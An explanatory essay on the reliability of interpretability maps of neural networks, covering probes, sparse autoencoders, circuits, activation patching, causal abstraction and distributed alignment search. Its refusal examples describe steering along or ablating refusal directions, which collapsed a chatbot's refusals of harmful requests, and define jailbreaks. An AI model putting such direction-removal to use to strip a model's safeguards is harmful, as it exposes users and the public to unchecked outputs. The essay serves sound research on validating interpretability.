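# How reliable are conclusions drawn from interpretability maps of neural networks?

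## What interpretability maps show and what readers conclude from them

An interpretability map links a neural network's internal activity to things a person can name, such as a concept, a variable in an algorithm or a step in a chain of causes. Researchers make these maps because nobody writes a network's inner workings by hand. People choose the training data and the training procedure, and the procedure then sets millions or billions of numerical weights that no one can read like a program. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how those weights turn an input into an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes its aims in AI safety as evaluating, predicting and controlling what a model does. Readers with these aims use maps to conclude, for example, that a chatbot has a concept of deception, that a certain component made it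 decline a request, or that it lacks a dangerous skill. Whether they are right depends on the network, the method that produced the map and their own reasoning.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. For each token, each layer of the model computes an activation, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, the layers share a running total called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks transform the information at each position, and both add their results to the total. Because the total is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual components.

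The simplest map would assign one meaning to each neuron, that is, to each number in a layer. According to Barez and colleagues, a neuron for "blue" would then have a high value on the word "blue" and a value close to zero elsewhere, and turning it up or down would push the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons fail this test because they respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity.

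The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, is superposition. The network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction across many neurons. With two neurons, only two directions can be at right angles. A third concept has to lie between them, so each neuron responds partly to several concepts. With thousands of neurons, a great many directions can be nearly at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

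Researchers therefore shifted from neurons to features. A feature is a direction, or a small subspace, in the space of activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. If d is the direction and h the activation, the product dᵀh (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how strongly the feature is present. There is good support for the weak claim that some concepts are directions, but not for the strong claim that all are, since researchers have also found concepts that lie on curves or spread over several interacting subspaces. A map made only of directions can miss those concepts.

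### Five things that go by the name of a map

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts some property of the text from activations. *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), gives an invented but typical example. Someone records the activations at layer 12 on texts with positive and negative sentiment and fits a classifier to them, which labels 92% of new texts correctly.

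A probe needs somebody to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without. It is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Training adjusts an encoder f and a decoder g so as to make

‖a − g(f(a))‖² + λ‖f(a)‖₁

small on average over many activations a. The first term grows when the reconstruction is bad, the second grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between them. For an example of use, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, took ready-made SAEs and looked at the point just before a chatbot begins its reply. They compared how often each feature was active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered, and kept the ten features with the largest difference.

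The features have no names after training. A person or another language model labels a feature by looking at texts on which it is active and writing a short description, such as "words of praise". The common way to score a label is to check whether it predicts when the feature is active on texts the labeller has not seen.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out one behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". No other components matter in this example, though Heimersheim and Nanda add that real circuits are messier.

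An attribution graph is a similar map for a single prompt, with features as its nodes. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a hypothetical graph might have an arrow from a "Colosseum" feature to a "Rome" feature and another from the "Rome" feature to the output word "Rome", each with a number for the strength of the influence. Researchers usually compute these graphs using a substitute model that stands in for parts of the original network, so a graph can also misrepresent the network where the substitute differs from it.

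### Three ways to interfere with a running network

Researchers test maps by changing activations while the network runs.

Ablation replaces a component's activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset. If this disrupts one of the network's behaviours, the component mattered to that behaviour under those conditions.

Patching replaces an activation with the value it took on a different prompt. For instance, a researcher might insert a value from "The Louvre is in" while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift in the model's output from "Rome" towards "Paris" suggests that the network handles landmarks at the patched location.

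Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates its answer. The experimenter checks whether the behaviour gets stronger or weaker as the multiple changes.

### From the network to the conclusion

A conclusion drawn from an interpretability map is reliable only if the map matches the network, the label matches the feature, and the reader's conclusion follows from what the map shows. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. For example, suppose an SAE feature is labeled "honesty". The map doesn't match the network if the feature is one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations and the model's own computation is organized differently. Joshi and colleagues describe a different failure, in which the label is at fault. If the honest passages in the texts used to name the feature were also the formal ones, "honesty"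 and "formality" would fit the data equally well, and the choice between them would reflect the texts rather than the network. Even if the map and label are both right and the feature does track talk of honesty, a reader who sees it active would be wrong to conclude that the model's present answer is true.

Much of the older literature on explaining language models relies on a distinction between faithful and plausible interpretations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst thing to give the judge, who will act on a reason that played no part in the forecast.

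Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system whose explanations help users without being faithful. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights are designed not to reflect how the model reached its answer. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because anyone able to judge an interpretation would already understand the model and wouldn't need the interpretation. This argument is persuasive for large models, but less so for a small network built to run a known algorithm, because the interpretation can be compared with that algorithm.

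They do not expect any map to be perfectly faithful. A map simplifies the network, so it must differ from the network on some inputs, and a critic can always find such an input. They propose asking how faithful a map is for a given model, task and range of inputs. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

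Even a faithful map can mislead readers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces the failures it discusses to how well users understand the model's reasoning process, and treats the persuasiveness of the interpretation as irrelevant. For example, a correct diagram of how a model picked one word can mislead someone who thinks it shows how the model picks words in general.

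What readers conclude falls roughly into six kinds. Refusal, the behaviour of a chatbot that declines a request, gives an example of each.

| Conclusion | Example | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents X | Activations at this layer carry information about whether the model will refuse | A readout that works on new prompts, with checks against related concepts |
| It uses X | Whether the model refuses depends on that information | A change to the activations that changes the output |
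| This is the mechanism | This component does a stated job in producing refusals | Predictions about which intermediate quantities will change and which will not |
| It is the only one | Nothing else in the network produces refusals | A search that rules out the alternatives |
| It holds on new inputs | The same component produces refusals to attacks nobody has yet tried | Tests on new kinds of prompt, or a reason why the effect should carry over |
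| X is absent | The network has no means of refusing such requests | A search that would have found X had it been there |

Researchers define the word "represents" in the top row differently. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call information represented when someone can decode it from the activations. Joshi and colleagues require more than decoding. Two papers can therefore report the same result and agree about the network, even if only one says that the model represents sentiment.

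### Pearl's three levels, with refusal as the example

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns whether A and B go together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactual, concerns whether B would have been different in a particular past case if A had been different. Evidence from one level does not settle a question at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues, who also audited 50 papers for claims that went beyond their evidence, apply these levels to refusal step by step.

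Researchers studying refusal first collect prompts and record whether the model refuses (y = 1) or complies (y = 0) for each. They then test whether the activation h at some layer helps predict the outcome, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't establish that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might hold some other concept that influences both h and the refusal.

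A probe trained to detect refusal may instead detect harmfulness, because in ordinary test data models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that in several chatbots, activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the formatting tokens that follow cluster by whether the model will refuse. The two groupings do not always match. Testing the probe on harmful requests that the model answers, and harmless ones that it refuses, would show whether it detects harmfulness or refusal.

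The experimenter then intervenes by setting the activation to a chosen value, written do(h := h̃), while leaving the rest of the computation alone, and compares the refusal rate with the usual rate. If the model refuses more often, the result shows that intervening here changes refusal under the test conditions. According to Joshi and colleagues, it does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals.

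Later findings on refusal support the caution about "the" mechanism. Earlier work had found a single direction that reduced refusals when removed and produced them when added. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven test sets, covering harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests too vague to answer and harmless requests that look dangerous. The cosine similarity between these directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and close to 0 for a few pairs. Yet steering along any one of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, for harmful and harmless prompts alike. The choice of direction instead changed how the model refused, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. A successful steering experiment would therefore have seemed to confirm any of the eleven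 as the refusal direction.

The counterfactual level concerns a single run on one prompt, and its answers don't extend to other prompts. For example, if a jailbreak x₀ produced the activation h₀ and the model complied, the question is which change to h₀ would have made the model refuse. Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: inferring from the observed run everything that shaped it, changing the one quantity of interest, and working out the result with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what the model would have said if layer 5 had taken the value it takes for the Colosseum. In their view, ordinary patching performs only the second step, because the other two require a model of how the hidden variables depend on one another.

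This demand looks odd when the subject is a computer program. A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but an experimenter can run the same prompt through the same weights with the same random seed, change one activation and read the output. This rerun does seem to show whether the output would have changed if the activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues leave some room for treating it as the counterfactual itself, since they list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. Most readers, however, want to know whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, and a rerun can show that only to the extent that "recognising harm" is the correct label for the activation.

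### Decodable and used

A probe, which is a classifier trained on a network's activations, may find information that the network doesn't use. The standard example is BERT, an early language model. A simple probe predicts parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, and people have taken this to mean that BERT uses parts of speech. According to Joshi and colleagues, however, Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that comparable probes also do well on random labels, so some of a probe's success comes from its capacity to memorise. Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that a probe's accuracy on a property does not correlate with how much that property matters to the model's task.

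The same gap exists in brains. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised it.

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers remove or alter it and look for a change downstream. A change shows that the component is causally relevant, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues cite zebra finches as a warning. Briefly silencing a certain song region stops the singing at once, but permanent damage to it causes only a passing deficit, because the sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits further along. Language models have the opposite problem. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. In both cases, the measured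 effect combines the component's own contribution with the response of the rest of the system. To identify a component's role, researchers have to state beforehand what operation it performs and which quantities should change as a result. A formal version of this test swaps values between inputs and compares the outcome with a proposed algorithm's prediction.

### Sufficient and necessary

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two directions of patching between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run ("denoising") shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run ("noising") shows which are necessary to maintain it.

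In the "Nobel Peace Prize" toy example, denoising identifies only the neuron in the second layer. Restoring that neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects all the clean computation before it. Restoring the attention head alone has no effect while the word "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words, so a researcher who ran only the denoising experiment would report a circuit of one neuron and miss the rest.

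The general pattern is that of logic gates. Suppose A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. If C needs both A and B (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the behaviour and reveals that component's role, but denoising only one does not restore the behaviour. If C needs just one of the two (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only A has no effect because B is enough, so A looks irrelevant.

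Real models contain backup components. In GPT-2 small, researchers mapped a circuit that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When they ablated one of its key heads, a backup head that does not normally take part in the task took over. Such backups tend to be incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda quote a finding that they replace about 70% of the lost effect, so experimenters can still observe the remaining 30%.

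Papers use "necessary" in slightly different senses. For Heimersheim and Nanda, a component is necessary if corrupting it breaks the behaviour on the prompts under test. Joshi and colleagues want to show that, for a particular input, the output would have been different without the component. They accept that running both kinds of patching is a practical step towards showing this. An average across prompts can hide the fact that a component is indispensable on half of them and idle on the rest.

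Neither test shows that a mechanism is the only one. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the unstated assumption that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that two networks can compute exactly the same function by different means, and reports that equally accurate networks do implement different circuits. Circuit claims can still be tested, and experiments on live models of up to 7.6 billion parameters certified 220 of the 223 that the paper examined. It seems that an experiment can often settle a claim once it is clear exactly what would falsify it.

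### New inputs, and absence

A patching result is specific to the prompts used. Patching between a prompt asking which country Angela Merkel leads and one asking the same about Joe Biden finds the components that distinguish the two people. It misses any component that represents "the answer is a country", because that component does the same thing on both prompts. Other kinds of evidence are equally specific to the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues list edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on texts from a different source.

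One well-controlled example is enough to show that a network has a feature or ability, but showing that it lacks one is harder, because the search must cover every place and every form in which it might occur. Barez and colleagues give verifying absence as one of the main reasons to look inside models, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Yet they also say that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, which makes a feature's absence from a map weak evidence that the network lacks it.

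A search for a concept X can find nothing even though the network represents X. SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained, and X may be in that part. They can also merge features that tend to occur together, so X may not have a separate feature. The network may represent X in a form that no single direction captures, or X may be a concept that people have no word for and therefore no label. If an ablation has no effect, a backup component may have taken over.

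When Joad and colleagues removed the direction they had derived from safety prompts, refusals of harmful requests collapsed. Anyone who tested only such requests might have reported that the model could no longer refuse, but it still refused requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond its abilities at a rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. A report that X is absent is only as reliable as the evidence that the search would have found X. The most direct way to get that evidence is to plant X in a network and check whether the search finds it.

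## Theory: when a map is faithful and why several maps can pass the same test

A researcher who claims that a network carries out a certain algorithm has to define "carries out". Matching outputs are not enough, because many different algorithms give the same answers. A complete list of weights and activations doesn't help either. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in a sense already know every low-level causal fact about a network, and that these facts don't make it understandable. People who study the weather or an economy have the same difficulty, which they handle by grouping many small variables into a few large ones. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a simplification is faithful to the system.

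### Matching interventions

The theory relates a high-level model to a network through an alignment. The high-level model is the proposed algorithm, written as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. The alignment assigns a part of the network to each variable, together with a function τ that translates the activations of that part into a value of the variable. The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N under this alignment if, for every input x and every intervention that sets a part I to a value i,

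τ(N[I←i](x)) = A[τ(I←i)](τ(x)).

A map is faithful if two procedures give the same result. In the first, the experimenter intervenes in the network and then translates the outcome into the algorithm's terms. In the second, the experimenter translates the input and the intervention first, then runs the algorithm with the corresponding change.

Nobody can try every value of an activation with thousands of entries, so researchers use values that the network produces. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input (the base) but replaces the aligned part's activation with its value from another input (the source). The algorithm predicts exactly what the output should then be.

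An experiment on addition shows how this works. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small further until it could add three numbers between 1 and 10 without errors. One hypothesis about its method is that it computes S = first + second and then adds the third number. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. On the source, S is 9. Inserting this value into the algorithm's run on the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. The network passes on this pair if it also outputs 12 after the experimenter copies the part aligned with S from the source run into the base run. Other outputs would suggest that the part carries something else:

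| What the copied part carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the sum | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The sum of all three | 15 |

Some pairs are less informative. With (4, 5, 3) as the source, a part that carries the whole sum would also pass, because 4 + 5 + 3 is also 12. With (2, 1, 8), the predicted output is 6, which the network would output even if the swap had no effect.

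Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs that come out as predicted:

IIA = (pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap) / (pairs tested).

This is the usual faithfulness score in work on causal abstraction. If the experimenter draws all the numbers at random, even a part that does nothing scores about 7% on the hypothesis about S, and a part that carries the whole sum scores 10%.

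Pîslar and colleagues tested the hypothesis at each of the network's 12 layers, along with rival hypotheses about other partial sums. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. Between those layers, "first + second" scored higher than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has not yet seen the third number when it processes the second. But none of these partial-sum hypotheses was fully accurate there. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a score of 70% in such a case would mean that the algorithm is mostly right or that it is a completely misleading account of what the network does.

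A high score can also be uninformative. The hypothesis that some part of the network holds the sum of all three numbers scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones where no addition had taken place. This hypothesis includes no intermediate step, so the experimenter searched for a part large enough to carry everything that affects the output, and copying such a part always produces the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report the strength of a hypothesis, which is the share of inputs for which it includes some intermediate step. They increase strength by combining algorithms that apply to different inputs. On a Boolean logic task with 64 possible inputs, one such combination covered 88% of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while each of its component algorithms covered less than half. But the procedure selects inputs by how well their swaps worked, so the 100% partly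 results from that selection.

### How distributed alignment search finds the part to swap

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how aligning a variable with its own neurons can fail. Their example is a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". The hidden values are the two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) rotated by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" if the hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, so the answer is "false". The input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28, so the answer is "true".

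With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the variable p makes both p and q true, so the algorithm predicts "true". But swapping the first neuron makes the hidden values 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the network answers "false". The network seems not to follow the algorithm, but only because the experimenter aligned p with the first neuron. If the experimenter first rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the coordinates are p and q, and every swap gives the predicted answer.

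Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and the number k of dimensions to swap. A matrix R with k rows, each of length one and at right angles to the others, defines the subspace. The swap changes the base activation to

h_new = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base),

which replaces the base's values within the subspace and leaves everything else alone. The network continues from h_new and produces an output. A training procedure compares this output with the algorithm's prediction, adjusts R slightly to bring them closer, and repeats this over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

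Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. For an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately, DAS found an alignment in the first layer with an IIA of 100%, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 60%. For a rival algorithm whose intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance. These figures are the best of three runs, and Geiger and colleagues calculated them on the same data they used to train the alignments.

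Their second experiment shows how a subspace can get a perfect score and still be mislabeled. They used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". DAS found a subspace that behaved in every swap like the variable "the first word entails the second". A further search inside this subspace split it into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace stored the two words, and it had passed as a representation of the relation between them because copying both words also copies their relation.

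### Rotated features and the sparsity penalty

Rotation is also a problem for sparse autoencoders, which look for features without a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network represents concept A by the direction (1, 0) and concept B by (0, 1). A text with both concepts then has the activation (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, so that the first lies along the diagonal between A and B, the same activation becomes (√2, 0), or about (1.41, 0). Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, so only the sparsity penalty, which is the total strength of the active features, distinguishes them. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones. Training therefore favours one feature for "A and B together" over the two directions that the network uses.

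For a text with A alone, the original axes have the lower penalty, 1 against 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. The outcome depends on how often the concepts occur together. If a share p of the texts with either concept contain both, the average penalty is 1 + p on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones. When p is above about 41%, the rotated axes have the lower average penalty. Two researchers studying the same network with different collections of text could therefore get different features, even though both sets would rebuild the activations perfectly.

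Real SAEs have many more features than this, so training can add a third one for the combination. The penalty is then 1 for a text with one concept and 1.41 for a text with both, and the average is lower than for either pair of axes. In that dictionary, the feature for A is inactive on texts that contain both concepts, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent A in those texts.

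The problem is identifiability, meaning whether the evidence singles out one answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that training an SAE does not show that its features are the only set that fits. They also cite proofs from 1999 and 2019 that, without additional assumptions, no method can recover underlying variables from unlabelled observations alone. Intervening on features does not by itself solve the problem. In the two-concept example, adding the diagonal direction to an activation pushes the output towards both A and B, which is also what would happen if "A and B together" were a real unit of the network.

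### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used a network small enough to count its explanations. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ. When both inputs are true, for example, "A or B" is true, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both false.

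One common interpretability strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. To test this strategy, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. To test that one, they took only two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched an algorithm's variables in every swap, which is an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each algorithm.

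The totals probably overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection that hardly matters. But Méloux and colleagues had already excluded relabelling, such as exchanging 0 and 1, and the result for the two algorithms doesn't depend on how one counts circuits. If a network passes a test perfectly for two different algorithms, the test can't establish which of them it uses.

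Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Another network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had two layers of 128 neurons followed by a few much smaller layers. The small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

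These networks are all tiny compared with a language model, and the tasks are trivial. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but argue that anyone who thinks so has to show why. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They also ask why an explanation should be ruled out just because it involves one more neuron than another.

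### Alignments without limits

The alignments in these experiments were either groups of neurons or rotations. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, therefore asked what happens if the alignment can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, for swaps between inputs, provided that five assumptions hold:

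- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues assume that activations keep all information about the input. In support, they prove that this almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. Their assumption about outputs can fail in theory, although in practice language models seem able to produce all of their possible outputs.

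The result holds because an unrestricted alignment can work like a lookup table if every activation reveals the input behind it. For each combination of base and source inputs, the alignment can contain an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, regardless of how the network normally computes its answers. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

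Proving that such an alignment exists doesn't show that anyone would find it, so the researchers also trained some alignments. The task was to supply the missing name in sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names were repeated in the same order or in reverse. The networks were language models from the Pythia series with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the alignments were small invertible neural networks.

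Only the two larger models could do the task after training, yet the alignments reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size with random weights. A random network has no procedure for choosing the right name, so the alignment must have supplied it. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. With the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex alignment scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The score of a linear alignment rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

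Findings about where a computation takes place also disappear when alignments are unrestricted. In the task with four objects, linear alignments for the two equalities work in the first layer and fail by the third, which seems to show how the network is organised. But Sutter and colleagues got near-perfect scores at all three layers with more flexible alignments. The algorithm based on the identity of the first object still scored near 50% with every alignment they used, apparently because even the flexible alignment was too small to learn the required function.

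### A patch through a dormant pathway

Even a linear alignment that involves only one direction can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how patching can change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. Their toy network has three hidden neurons and copies its input x to its output. In a normal run, the hidden values are (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the third neuron contributes to the output.

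The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output. Suppose we patch along the diagonal between the first two neurons, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). Their difference along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output, as if the diagonal stored x. Yet patching either of the first two neurons alone leaves the output at 1.

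The patch works because the diagonal combines two unrelated properties. The first neuron differs between the inputs, and the second affects the output. DAS could select this direction, because it searches for any direction whose patch has the desired effect. Makelov and colleagues report such directions in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit for completing sentences with the right name. They expect to find them in most MLP layers that lie between two components that pass information to each other. They also use the idea to explain why a fact in a language model can sometimes be edited by changing weights where it doesn't seem to be stored. Such an edit could work by opening a dormant pathway.

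Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by splitting a direction into a part that the next weights map to zero and a remainder, then patching along the remainder alone. If most of the effect disappears, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third neuron of the toy network, which is plainly the right answer. The part mapped to zero is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test counts the correct direction as illusory.

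This counterexample works only if the remainder is left at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales it to length one, which they expect to make the result worse. In the toy network, however, the rescaled patch gives 5 again. It also gives 5 for the misleading diagonal, because the network's output depends on only one direction and both remainders lie along it. The toy example is therefore too simple to show whether the test works in a real layer.

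Wu and colleagues argue more generally that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so even a correct direction will usually include some of that variation. They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Patches in the MLP layers produced the predicted name in only 0.0% to 4.2% of cases, while the unpatched model is right in 91.6%. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a patch narrows the gap between the two names' scores, and a patch can narrow this gap a good deal without changing which name scores higher.

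Whether the dispute matters depends on what the reader wants to conclude. The diagonal in the toy network works for controlling the output, but it does not show how the network copies its input on ordinary runs, and a high IIA would not have revealed this. Makelov and colleagues seem to be right when the goal is to explain ordinary runs. They accept that the method can succeed, and they give an example from the same sentence-completion task. There they found a direction for the order of the names at a location predicted by earlier work on the circuit, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the components involved. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the problem than patches inside MLP layers.

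### What narrows the choice

The most common remedy is to limit the alignment, usually to rotations. This rules out lookup tables of the kind in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. It also helps with random networks if they are small enough. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks with 16 input dimensions, the IIA did not exceed chance in small networks, but it rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Choosing a limit also means assuming something about how the network stores information, and the swaps do not test that assumption. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to trust the linear alignments, whose scores followed the model's learning, but admit they cannot justify this formally. They recommend linear alignments where there is independent reason to think that the features in question are linear. In other cases, researchers have to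 weigh an alignment's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that. Even a strict limit does not guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues allowed only groups of neurons, which is stricter than allowing rotations, and still found 159 perfect alignments.

More varied data can rule out explanations that a limit does not. In the addition task, a source can distinguish "first + second" from the whole sum only if its third number differs from the base's. Similarly, in the two-concept example, the penalty favours the original axes once enough texts contain only one of the concepts. Joshi and colleagues apply this idea in a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in some unknown set of concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always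 change together in the pairs. Variety in the network's own training may also matter. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations in networks that had learned several logic gates at once, although the effect levelled off after four.

Tests on held-out inputs expose alignments that have memorised their training data if the new inputs differ from that data in the right respect. Sutter and colleagues' alignments did well on new sentences with familiar names, but the IIA was low when none of the names had appeared in training. A researcher who had tested only sentences with familiar names would have concluded that the alignment captured how the model handles names in general.

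Testing on held-out inputs cannot distinguish between explanations that agree on every input, and noise-free XOR has only four possible inputs. Researchers may therefore be left with several explanations whatever they do. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the purpose is to predict or control the network, as long as researchers state that purpose. For claims about how the network works, it is safer to assert only what all the remaining explanations share.

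## Intervention experiments on circuits

A researcher who proposes a circuit claims that the rest of the network doesn't matter to the behaviour, but doesn't have to say which algorithm the network follows. To test the claim, the researcher runs the network on a prompt and replaces the values outside the circuit, while the circuit computes as usual. If the output stays about the same, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour under the conditions of the test.

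The replacement values can be zeros, averages over many prompts, or values from another prompt. The last option, called resampling, is an interchange intervention on everything outside the circuit at once.

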